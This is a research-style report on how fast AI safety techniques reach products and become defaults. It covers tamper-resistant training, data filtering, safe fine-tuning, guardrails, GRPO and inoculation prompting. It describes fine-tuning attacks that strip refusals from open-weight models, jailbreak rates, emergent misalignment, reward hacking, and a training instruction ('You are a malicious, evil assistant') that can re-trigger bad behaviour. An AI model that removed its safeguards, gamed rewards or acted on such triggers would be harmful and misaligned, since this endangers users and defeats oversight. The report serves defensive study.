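The lags in the table start in October 2023, when the paper on GPT-3.5 Turbo appeared. Because that paper described a problem and discussed possible remedies, the lags measure how quickly companies responded to a risk. OpenAI's screening shows that companies didn't always learn of the risk from a paper.

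| Milestone | Data screening | Testing the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| First paper | October 2023: 0 months | October 2023: 0 months |
| First product | August 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning: −2 months | May 2024, GPT-4 fine-tuning on Azure: 7 months; OpenAI by August 2024: at most 10 months |
| Library | Not applicable, since the provider runs the check | Not applicable, since the provider runs the check |
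| Cloud | May 2024, Azure: 7 months; still labelled a preview in November 2025 | May 2024, Azure: 7 months; still labelled a preview in November 2025 |
| Default | August 2023, automatic for OpenAI's customers: −2 months | May 2024, automatic for GPT-4 on Azure: 7 months |
| End of OpenAI's service | Last new jobs on 6 January 2027 | Last new jobs on 6 January 2027 |

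## Protecting open-weight models from harmful fine-tuning

Nobody checks how people fine-tune a downloaded model, so any protection has to be in its weights already. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to build in this protection, but developers have adopted very few. In the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families of 2025, no developer mentions training a model to resist harmful fine-tuning. Six mention removing harmful material from the training data, which costs less and seems to work better.

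### What an attacker can change

Anyone who downloads a model can delete its filters or fine-tune it to stop refusing, which takes little compute with LoRA. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have made thousands of modified open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

A model can lose its refusals without becoming less capable. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues used additional reinforcement learning to reward it for answering unsafe requests (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The resulting model refused almost none of these requests and kept its general abilities.

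Some defences try to make a model's refusals survive fine-tuning. Others try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that it can't provide that knowledge even if it stops refusing. Researchers usually measure both kinds by the number of fine-tuning steps they withstand. In each step, the training software runs the model on a small batch of examples and adjusts its weights once.

### Rehearsing the attack during training

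Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make harmful fine-tuning fail. Their method, TAR, first scrambles the model's internal representation of hazardous text. It then goes through 750 rounds of practice:

1. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. It measures how much the attack achieved.
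3. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less, while keeping its behaviour on ordinary text close to what it was.

The adjustment tries to reduce

loss = λ₁ × (success of the attack) + λ₂ × (damage to ordinary abilities)

For biology, the researchers set λ₁ to 4 and λ₂ to 1. They also had to choose how to measure the attack's success. When they rewarded errors by the attacked copy, the model learned to make huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then caught up. Rewarding the copy's uncertainty about the next word worked much better.

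In tests on Llama 3 8B, the unprotected model answered 70.5% of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology correctly, and the TAR model 28.1%. Guessing would score 25%. The TAR model averaged 35.2% across up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. With the best earlier method tested, the score rose to 61.3% after the attacks. But TAR also cut accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. Averaged over the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity tests, this loss was 10.6 percentage points.

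TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks worked on the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

Tamirisa and colleagues had claimed that TAR resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but outside testers recovered most of the hidden knowledge by making small changes to how they ran the attacks (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*). The testers also found that TAR did more damage than its inventors' tests had shown. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 74% to under 5%, and one version often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. In their revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

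Qi and colleagues don't conclude that such defences are worthless. They compare a well-made claim about a defence to the rating on a safe, which might mean only that the safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

More recent results are no better. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For every model, at least one attack made it far more harmful while leaving most of its ability intact. TAR reduced the worst harmfulness score somewhat, but the TAR model scored only 18% on a hard general-knowledge test, compared with 45% for the unprotected model, partly because it answered in the wrong format.

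Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, and none held up against full-strength attacks. Some helped against a much weaker attack in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. On one model, a carefully tuned defence cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. These methods might protect a company that carelessly leaves a few harmful examples in its training data, but they wouldn't stop someone determined to remove the safeguards.

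Casper and colleagues see the same gap across the field. Developers of defences often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but outsiders have confirmed resistance to at most around several hundred steps of such fine-tuning. Each step uses a batch of examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks from the raw numbers.

### Leaving the knowledge out

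In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, whereas TAR tries to hide knowledge a model already has. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, built a two-stage filter for pretraining data. The first stage searches each document for terms common in papers on dangerous biology. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to need a closer look. In the second stage, a small language model reads the remaining documents and removes those too close to the dangerous subject. Running that model took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

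The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for the main part of pretraining they skipped the second stage and dropped every document the word search had flagged, 8.4% of the total. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

The researchers attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training defences they were compared with. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those defences, circuit breaking, but it didn't produce dangerous knowledge in the filtered models, which had never learned much of it.

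In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and a forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at around $200. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, but they expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. The collection they used for the attack and its test questions had cost over $200,000 to create, and the collection contained only fairly harmless stand-ins for real weapons knowledge. If they are right, filtering will protect best on subjects where good text is scarce.

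The filtered models could also still answer questions about the missing subject when given a passage containing the answer, so an agent with web search might look up what was left out of its training data. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

Filtering has worked less well for bad behaviour than for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because explaining a laboratory procedure requires precise facts, whereas producing toxic text doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

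It is less clear how well filtering works on larger models. The *Deep Ignorance* models were less capable than other open models of their size, and Hossain and colleagues did not test this kind of defence. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it reused the filters for dangerous weapons knowledge that it had built for GPT-4o and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the halving. But a model can learn a subject from half the available text, so this result is weak evidence against removing nearly all of it.

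Researchers are already trying to improve on simple filtering. A filter that judges whole documents either misses some dangerous passages or discards useful text with them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore filters individual tokens. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead confines a subject to particular weights during training and then erases those weights, which works better when text is mislabelled. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also trained the model to get worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject, medicine. To catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as one trained with filtering alone.

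### Keeping a model safe during ordinary fine-tuning

Other methods are for people who might make a model harmful by accident. The simplest is to mix safety examples, such as dangerous requests followed by refusals, into the training data.

Removing harmful samples from training data may not be enough. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) retrained vision-language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters after removing these samples, but this only partly restored their safety. With the harmful samples left in, LoRA produced less safe models than full fine-tuning did, even though it trains far fewer weights, probably because it learns more readily from a small number of examples, including harmful ones.

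*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) changes the fine-tuning method itself. It projects the LoRA weights from selected layers onto directions that fit the model's existing safety training, keeping the part of each change that lies along those directions and dropping the rest. Hsu and colleagues call the method a "one-liner patch" to LoRA. They report that a model fine-tuned on purely malicious data stayed about as safe as the original, and that a model fine-tuned on a mixture of good and bad data also kept its performance on the customer's task.

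That result doesn't mean Safe LoRA can stop an attacker, who would use ordinary LoRA instead. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences that work during or after fine-tuning rely on someone controlling the process. A cloud provider has that control, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't. *TamperBench* focuses on defences that developers apply before release, so it doesn't independently check Safe LoRA's results.

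### What the training libraries offer

In June 2026, the documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, listed 16 trainers, including ones for DPO, reward models and several kinds of reinforcement learning. None was for tamper-resistant training or for preserving safety during fine-tuning. TRL would probably include these methods if they were becoming standard.

Axolotl and Unsloth build on TRL, and LLaMA-Factory uses it for some methods. None of them gets a defense against harmful fine-tuning from TRL, though any of them could add its own. Hugging Face's March 2026 comparison of nine post-training libraries had no category for safety. Safe LoRA would fit most naturally in PEFT, Hugging Face's LoRA library, but TRL's list of trainers doesn't show whether PEFT has something similar.

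Some users may still protect their models without the missing trainers, since mixing safety examples into the data needs no new code and works with TRL's ordinary trainers. But they have to think of it themselves. Hugging Face plans to have TRL print warnings during training about problems such as underused memory and rewards that teach the model nothing. These could also include a warning that the model has stopped refusing dangerous requests.

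*TamperBench*, an open research framework, includes working versions of seven defences, along with attacks to test them. *TamperTest*, another open framework, measures a model's safety and ability throughout an attack instead of only before and after. These tools make it easier to compare defences, but they don't add one to an ordinary fine-tuning job.

### What developers of open models report

Casper and colleagues selected the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released language models in 2025. They examined the documentation for each organisation's most-downloaded model family as of 15 October 2025.

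| Safeguard | Families whose reports mention it | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 | Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Granite 3.3, Phi-4 |
| Testing the model after harmful tampering | 1 of 10 | gpt-oss |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 of 10 | – |

Of the reports on Chinese models, the one for Alibaba's Qwen3 has one to three sentences on data curation, while those for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 mention none of the three safeguards. Casper and colleagues also examined image and video models because people often use them for deepfakes, and only the documentation for FLUX and Wan mentions data curation for safety.

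A developer may do more than it reports. The six mentions also overstate how common the *Deep Ignorance* approach is, because some describe choosing data for later stages of training, where it may do less to prevent tampering. The count stops in October 2025, so it doesn't cover any changes in practice since then. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, suggests that filtering is still fairly basic in places. It describes removing sexual content and personal data before pretraining, and leaves filters for individual harms to the future.

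OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss remain the exception. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of over a million dollars, and tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Overall, it still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for "High" risk. This result helped OpenAI decide to release gpt-oss.

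Such a test does not protect the model, but it can give a developer a reason to hold it back. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found little public evidence that other open-weight developers test their models comprehensively with the safeguards removed. The tests could also be useful to closed developers, because *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that the success of some tampering attacks correlates with the success of new attacks that use only prompts.

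### Why so few of these methods have become standard

Poor performance is probably enough to explain why tamper-resistant training has not become a default. A developer would have to accept a noticeably worse model for a safeguard that outsiders have repeatedly removed. Open-weight developers compete partly on test scores, so a loss of ten points would be hard to justify even if the defence worked.

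Attackers gain nothing from being stopped, but TAR doesn't need their cooperation because the developer applies it before release. An ordinary company that wants its chatbot to stay polite would benefit from Safe LoRA, so the lack of a trainer in TRL may have more to do with low awareness or weak demand than with a lack of benefit to users. Hugging Face promotes methods according to how much people use them, and few people are likely to ask for protection against a side effect they haven't noticed.

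The lack of anyone in charge matters most for methods like Safe LoRA. A cloud provider could apply such a method to every customer's fine-tuning job, but nobody can require people who train models on their own machines to use it.

Data filtering avoids most of these obstacles. One developer can do it before release, and every copy of the model then lacks the filtered knowledge. Users don't have to install anything, and attackers have no filter to switch off. Filtering takes little computing, and models have lost almost no measured ability outside the filtered subject. These advantages probably explain why it is the one approach developers commonly report. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* says that most leading AI companies use some basic form of it.

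Filtering still has drawbacks for the developer. It has to happen before pretraining, and a mistake may not show up until the end of a long and expensive run. It can also remove knowledge that legitimate users want, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders need to understand many of the same things as attackers.

Wallace and colleagues judged gpt-oss partly by how much danger it added beyond that of other capable open models already available, and found that it added little. This is a reasonable way to judge a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, none has much reason to be the first to filter thoroughly, since an attacker can download someone else's model. Casper and colleagues also think that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest that existing law could put pressure on developers,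 who could be liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm.

Because the methods perform poorly, it is hard to tell how much weak incentives contribute to developers ignoring them. A good test would be a post-training defence that survived outside attacks and lowered capability scores by only a point or two. If developers ignored that defence as well, weak incentives would become the better explanation.

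### The five milestones

The starting dates are when *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, *Deep Ignorance* and *Safe LoRA* appeared. Developers were filtering data for safety before *Deep Ignorance*, so its zeros mean only that the practice was already in use when it appeared.

| Milestone | Tamper-resistant training: lag from August 2024 | Pretraining data filtering: lag from August 2025 | Safety-preserving fine-tuning: lag from May 2024 |
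|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 0 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| First product | More than 14 months: no mention in the ten model families' reports as of October 2025 | At most 0 months: gpt-oss in August 2025, with filters from GPT-4o | No clear date |
| Library | More than 22 months: not among TRL's trainers in June 2026, though *TamperBench* had research code by February | No clear date for a widely used library; the researchers released their own code | More than 25 months: not among TRL's trainers in June 2026 |
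| Cloud | No clear date | Not applicable, since the developer filters the data before release | No clear date |
| Default | More than 14 months, on the same evidence as for products | At most 0 months for users of gpt-oss, with a milder filter than the study's | More than 25 months in TRL |

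## What predicts the speed of adoption

Developers of open models have adopted data filtering but not tamper-resistant training, although a single company can do either before release. The eight cases include several such contrasts, and the table compares their lags in months. "Not yet" means that nobody had publicly reached the milestone when last checked, and the number is the wait up to then.

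| Technique and starting date | First product | Library | Cloud | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, June 2017 | 55 for a simpler method, 65 in full | At most 33 for the first code | 74, preview | 55 or 65 |
| DPO, May 2023 | 5 | At most 3 | 19, preview | 11 |
| LoRA, June 2021 | At most 21 | At most 20 | 28, or at most 25 if Google's method counts | At most 35 |
| Constitutional classifiers, January 2025 | 4 | Not yet, over 22 | 4 | 4 |
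| Open-source guardrails, late 2023 | About 0 | About 0 | No clear date | Not yet, over 35 |
| Azure jailbreak detection, from its preview in November 2023 | 0 | Not applicable | 0 to preview, 10 to general availability | 8, for new deployments |
| Azure detection of indirect attacks, from its preview in March 2024 | 0 | Not applicable | 0 to preview, 6 to general availability | Not yet, over 32 |
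| Bedrock Guardrails, from their preview in November 2023 | 0 | Not applicable | 0 to preview, 5 to general availability | Not yet, over 36 |
| Checks on hosted fine-tuning, October 2023 | −2 for data screening, 7 for model tests | Not applicable | 7, preview | −2 and 7 |
| Tamper-resistant training, August 2024 | Not yet, over 14 | Not yet, over 22 | No clear date | Not yet, over 14 |
| Pretraining data filtering, August 2025 | At most 0 | No clear date | Not applicable | At most 0 |
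| Safety-preserving fine-tuning, May 2024 | No clear date | Not yet, over 25 | No clear date | Not yet, over 25 |

The lags in the table start at different kinds of events, so the table is better for comparing which techniques became defaults than for comparing how many months they took. The lags for cloud filters start at a preview release, when most of the work was already done. Developers were also filtering data before the paper used as the starting point for that technique.

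### Seven candidate predictors

Seven features of a technique might plausibly affect whether it becomes a default:

- Product benefit: whether customers would prefer the product with the technique even if they cared nothing about safety.
- Running cost: whether the technique adds computing to every request.
- Loss of ability or extra refusals: whether customers would notice that the product does less.
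- Fit: whether the technique slots into code and routines that the installer already has.
- Parties: whether one company can turn it on for everyone, or each developer has to act.
- Who bears the harm: whether the harm it prevents would fall on the installer and its customers, or on outsiders.
- Obligation: whether a law or a public promise sets a date.

In the next table, a plus means the feature favours adoption, a minus means it works against adoption, and a 0 means it does neither or a bit of both. The total is the number of pluses minus the number of minuses.

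| Technique | Benefit | Cost | Loss | Fit | Parties | Harm | Obligation | Total | Default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | + | + | 0 | + | + | + | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| LoRA | + | + | 0 | + | + | 0 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| RLHF | + | + | 0 | − | + | + | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Pretraining data filtering | 0 | + | 0 | + | + | − | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Checks on hosted fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | − | + | + | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
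| Constitutional classifiers | 0 | − | − | + | + | − | + | 0 | Yes |
| Azure jailbreak detection | 0 | − | − | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 0 | − | − | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Safety-preserving fine-tuning | 0 | + | 0 | 0 | − | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 | + | − | − | + | − | 0 | −1 | No |
| Open-source guardrails | 0 | − | − | 0 | − | 0 | 0 | −3 | No |
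| Azure detection of indirect attacks | 0 | − | − | − | − | + | 0 | −3 | No |

Many of these scores are debatable. For example, open-source guardrails get a 0 for fit because the tools vary. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open-source AI and safety, notes that Guardrails AI works with LangChain, while NeMo Guardrails has its own language for controlling conversations.

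All five techniques with a positive total became defaults, and the three with a negative total didn't. The four with a total of 0 split evenly. However, the totals don't predict how quickly a technique became a default. DPO, LoRA and RLHF have the highest totals but took longer than the other four that succeeded, none of which needed more than eight months. The different starting points explain some of this. RLHF and LoRA also couldn't become defaults until there was a model worth using them on, which none of the seven predictors covers.

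Fit alone predicts adoption as well as any other predictor. The rule that techniques with a plus for fit become defaults and others don't is correct in 10 of the 12 cases, all but RLHF and Bedrock Guardrails. The same rule applied to the number of parties is also correct in 10 cases, but this is partly true by definition, because a default needs somebody with the power to set it.

Whom a technique protects predicts almost nothing about whether it becomes a default. Two of the three techniques that mainly protect outsiders became defaults, the same share as for those that mainly protect the installer and its customers. Companies often neglect outsiders, but data filtering was cheap and Anthropic had promised to protect its models against weapons-related misuse. Companies seem willing to protect outsiders when it costs them little or when they have committed to it.

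### Rogers's five attributes

The sociologist Everett Rogers studied how new ideas spread among farmers, doctors and many other groups. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, he argued that five attributes of an innovation affect how fast people adopt it. Relative advantage is how much better it seems than what it replaces. Compatibility is how well it suits people's existing needs and habits, and complexity is how hard it is to understand and use. Trialability is how easily people can try it on a small scale, and observability is how easily they can see its results.

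Relative advantage, compatibility and complexity overlap with the list above. Product benefit, running cost and loss of ability all affect relative advantage, while fit with existing code depends on both compatibility and complexity. DPO did well on all three because developers got results similar to RLHF's from the same data with a much simpler training setup.

Trialability and observability also help predict adoption. A company can try a content filter on a small share of its traffic, but it has to train a model from scratch to try data filtering properly. A better chatbot is easy to notice, whereas a failed jailbreak leaves almost nothing to see. Most safety techniques are preventive innovations, which people adopt now to avoid something bad that may never happen. Rogers later argued that such innovations spread slowly for this reason.

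The five attributes cover little about who bears the harm or about obligations. Rogers mostly studied people deciding for themselves, but he treated the type of decision as a separate influence and expected decisions involving more people to take longer. That expectation agrees with the result for the number of parties.

### Four pairs of similar cases

Comparing similar cases removes some of the differences between techniques, though never all of them.

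RLHF and DPO learn from the same kind of data and have the same purpose, but DPO is much simpler. DPO became a default after 11 months, while RLHF took at least 55. Simplicity probably helped, but comparing the two methods doesn't separate its effect from that of timing. DPO appeared six months after ChatGPT, when developers already had good language models, a training library and customers. How well a method fits the surrounding code also changes as that code changes. According to Hugging Face, reward models seemed essential under PPO, became optional with DPO, and then returned as programs that check answers.

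Anthropic developed two generations of constitutional classifiers with the same aim, and the second cost far less to run. It deployed the first within four months, while the second has no confirmed date for blocking live traffic. This suggests that a deadline can affect the speed of adoption more than cost does. However, the second generation was a replacement for a safeguard that already worked, so waiting was less risky, and Anthropic may have switched without announcing it. Anthropic's classifiers covered many more subjects by mid-2026, but comparing the two generations doesn't establish whether lower costs or more dangerous models led to that expansion.

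Azure's jailbreak detection and Bedrock Guardrails both entered preview in November 2023 and score the same on every predictor. Microsoft made its filter a default eight months later, but Amazon still leaves the choice to its customers. Amazon bills customers separately for guardrails, Azure OpenAI served models from a single developer, and Microsoft already had other filters on by default. Pricing, the range of models and company policy all differ, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Google turned its adjustable filters off for new models, which also suggests that a default depends on the company's judgement as well as the technique.

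Fine-tuning can damage a model's safety training in the same way on a cloud service and on a private machine, but a provider checks the result only on a cloud service. This is good evidence that control over fine-tuning affects adoption, although the available tools also differ. A provider can test the finished model, while the developer of an open-weight model has to rely on defences that outsiders have repeatedly broken. Safety-preserving fine-tuning would be a fairer comparison because the same method could run in both places. There is no clear date for any cloud provider using it, which suggests that control alone isn't enough for adoption.

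### GRPO: popular after a visible success

Predictors chosen to suit twelve techniques should also work on others. In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that developers use to improve models' reasoning.

PPO compares each answer's reward with a separate model's estimate of what to expect. GRPO drops this model. The software has the language model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the rest of the group. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives the formula:

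Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G) ) / std(r₁ … r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers and std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Aᵢ, the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages answer i.

Suppose a model answers a maths question eight times and gets it right twice. A program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight answers were right, the rewards would be identical and the model would learn nothing from the question. The training method in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses only groups of answers with at least one right and one wrong.

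GRPO keeps PPO's limit on large changes. For each token, training tries to increase

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, training gains nothing more from a token in a good answer once the token has become 20% more likely.

GRPO saves memory by using one fewer model than PPO, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that it often needs many more answers per question. GRPO gave good results from the start, raising the score of DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter maths model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

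That model was already a product, so the first product lag is zero, but wide use came later. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that attracted worldwide attention, in January 2025, 11 months after the paper. By March, SWE-RL was using GRPO to train models to fix software, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). *Reasoning Curriculum* attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and the success of R1. By February 2026, TRL and other training libraries widely used a version of GRPO's loss, according to *PrAg-PO* (2026), so the library lag is at most 24 months and probably much shorter. A month later, Hugging Face compared nine libraries and found that six supported GRPO or something close to it, while five supported DPO.

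GRPO would score 4, with a plus for each of benefit, cost, fit and parties, which correctly predicts that developers would adopt it. But it would have scored the same in February 2024, so the score doesn't explain why adoption came only after R1. Rogers's concept of observability explains the delay better, because a modest gain on a maths benchmark interested specialists, whereas R1 was a reasoning model that anyone could try.

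### Inoculation prompting: in use within four months

Inoculation prompting is a better test because it is a safety technique. It addresses emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start behaving badly in unrelated conversations.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reduced the wider misbehaviour that can follow from training a model to write insecure code. It did this by asking for the bad behaviour during training, with an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example, and removing the instruction after training. The trained models still wrote insecure code but rarely misbehaved in other ways.

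Tan and colleagues also tried the method on a harmless problem. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, which normally taught it both habits. When each example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The wording of the instruction matters, because a similar prompt that didn't mention the insecure code failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

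Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch the mathematics. Roughly,

change without the instruction = k × ( trait in the training data − trait the model already shows with the instruction )

where k is the share of the learning that carries over once the instruction is gone. Suppose 90% of the training answers are in Spanish and the instruction already gets the model to use Spanish 80% of the time. Training has to add only 10 percentage points. If k is 0.5, the model's use of Spanish without the instruction rises by 5 points. With ordinary training, a model that started at 5% would have to rise by 85. A good instruction therefore brings out the unwanted trait as strongly as possible and the wanted one as little as possible.

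Both papers appeared in October 2025. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had used inoculation prompting in "our highest-risk settings" when training Claude Opus 4.6, which it released that month. The technique therefore took at most four months to reach a first product, and users of that model got it without asking. Anthropic wanted to limit reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. The report also mentions training environments in which the model solved maths problems under an inoculation prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) adds that Anthropic used the technique as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

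The technique would score 3, with a plus for each of cost, fit and parties. It needs no extra data, new training objective or access to the model's internals, and it doesn't make the finished model more expensive to serve. A developer only has to put a sentence in front of some training examples. The predictors again favour adoption, and this time adoption was quick.

Strong evidence can't explain how quickly inoculation prompting was adopted. Anthropic warned in its own account of the research that it could be hard to pick a good prompt in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a forum post, reports that no prompt its author tried worked cleanly on a more realistic set of reward hacks. Later work also found a security problem, because anyone who types the training instruction, or something like it, may bring the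 bad behaviour back. In one of Africa and Holmes's tests, 32% of a model's answers were misaligned when users did this. The researchers cut the figure to 0.1% by replacing the English instruction with an invented token that users can't type, but their version failed to prevent flattery and harassment.

Anthropic could try an unproven technique because trying it took few resources and it could be combined with others. Anthropic's researchers had also helped develop it. The company had similarly put Constitutional AI into a product three months after publication and constitutional classifiers after four. Having a technique's inventors at a company with a product looks like an eighth predictor of fast adoption, but it isn't sufficient. RLHF's inventors worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and their method took more than four years to reach a product. Having the inventors in-house may matter only when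 the company already has a suitable model.

GRPO and inoculation prompting were both adopted, so we can't tell from them whether the predictors would also identify techniques that fail to spread. Intent anchoring, a way of checking an AI agent's steps, has not been adopted so far. It would get a minus for both cost and the number of parties, which is consistent with its lack of adoption, but it may just be too new.

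### Do obligations cause adoption?

Constitutional classifiers are the only one of the twelve techniques with a plus for obligation. Without it, their total would be −1, the same as tamper-resistant training. Anthropic's promise to add protections before releasing more dangerous models is the most convincing explanation for why it accepted the drawbacks.

According to the November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, over half of them in 2025. The frameworks mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and AI acting on its own. Possible responses include limiting access and delaying deployment.

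The promises can also change what companies do in small ways. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model. It published the report for Opus 4.6 within days of the model's release, according to Anthropic's description of Opus 4.6. Because of the promise, Anthropic no longer had to make a difficult judgement about the model's abilities to decide whether a report was necessary.

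A company's concern for safety may lead it both to make promises and to install safeguards, so the promises may not cause the safeguards. OpenAI had its own framework and built a similar two-stage filter at about the same time as Anthropic, so comparing the two doesn't show whether having a framework leads a company to add safeguards. Comparing companies with and without frameworks would be more useful, but it requires knowing which safeguards each one runs.

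Companies can also revise their promises, so a date in a company's own policy is firm only until the company changes the policy. *joanv's shortform*, a forum comment, dates the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to 24 February 2026 and notes that Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to its staff on the same day. The shared date doesn't show that Anthropic changed the policy to suit the model.

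The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, puts outside pressure on companies. It is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, whose duties for these models began to apply that August. The code covers risk assessment and safeguards but largely lets companies choose which techniques to use. Constitutional classifiers, Azure's default filters and the checks on hosted fine-tuning all came before the code, so it can't have caused them unless the companies acted in anticipation of it. Its effect should be easier to see in techniques that become defaults from 2026 onwards.

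*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that under the newer White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and neither deadline is for adopting a particular technique. But an auditor could speed up adoption by asking why a company lacks a safeguard that its competitors use. If all six companies add the same safeguard soon after the standards appear, that would be stronger evidence that obligations speed up adoption than one company keeping its own promise.

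### What practitioners say

Companies usually call their work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety "responsible AI". An August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, examined 161 studies of people who build AI products. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Start-ups had particular trouble supporting it.

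Practitioners described four ways to win more support: making the work easier, arguing that it would protect long-term profits and reputation, pointing to customers who wanted it, and citing present and future regulation. These closely match fit, running cost, product benefit and obligation. Practitioners didn't list harm to outsiders separately, which is consistent with how poorly it predicted adoption speed in the twelve cases.

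Customer demand seems persuasive when it is specific. In two of the studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support after customers asked for it. Adoption also depends on whether a tool fits the way practitioners work. Researchers often test their tools without the deadlines and routines of a real company, and practitioners then find them unsuitable. Before 2022, few practitioners knew the free toolkits for measuring unfairness, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360. Studies since 2023 describe people using them regularly, although some misunderstand the results.

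Companies that expect regulation can start hiring staff and writing policies before a law takes effect. Deng and colleagues warn that this can lead to symbolic compliance, in which a company sets up committees and paperwork without changing its products. They compare it to American employers' responses to anti-discrimination law, which sometimes produced formal procedures without real reform. Similarly, the date a safety filter became a tool's default would be misleading if the filter blocked very little.

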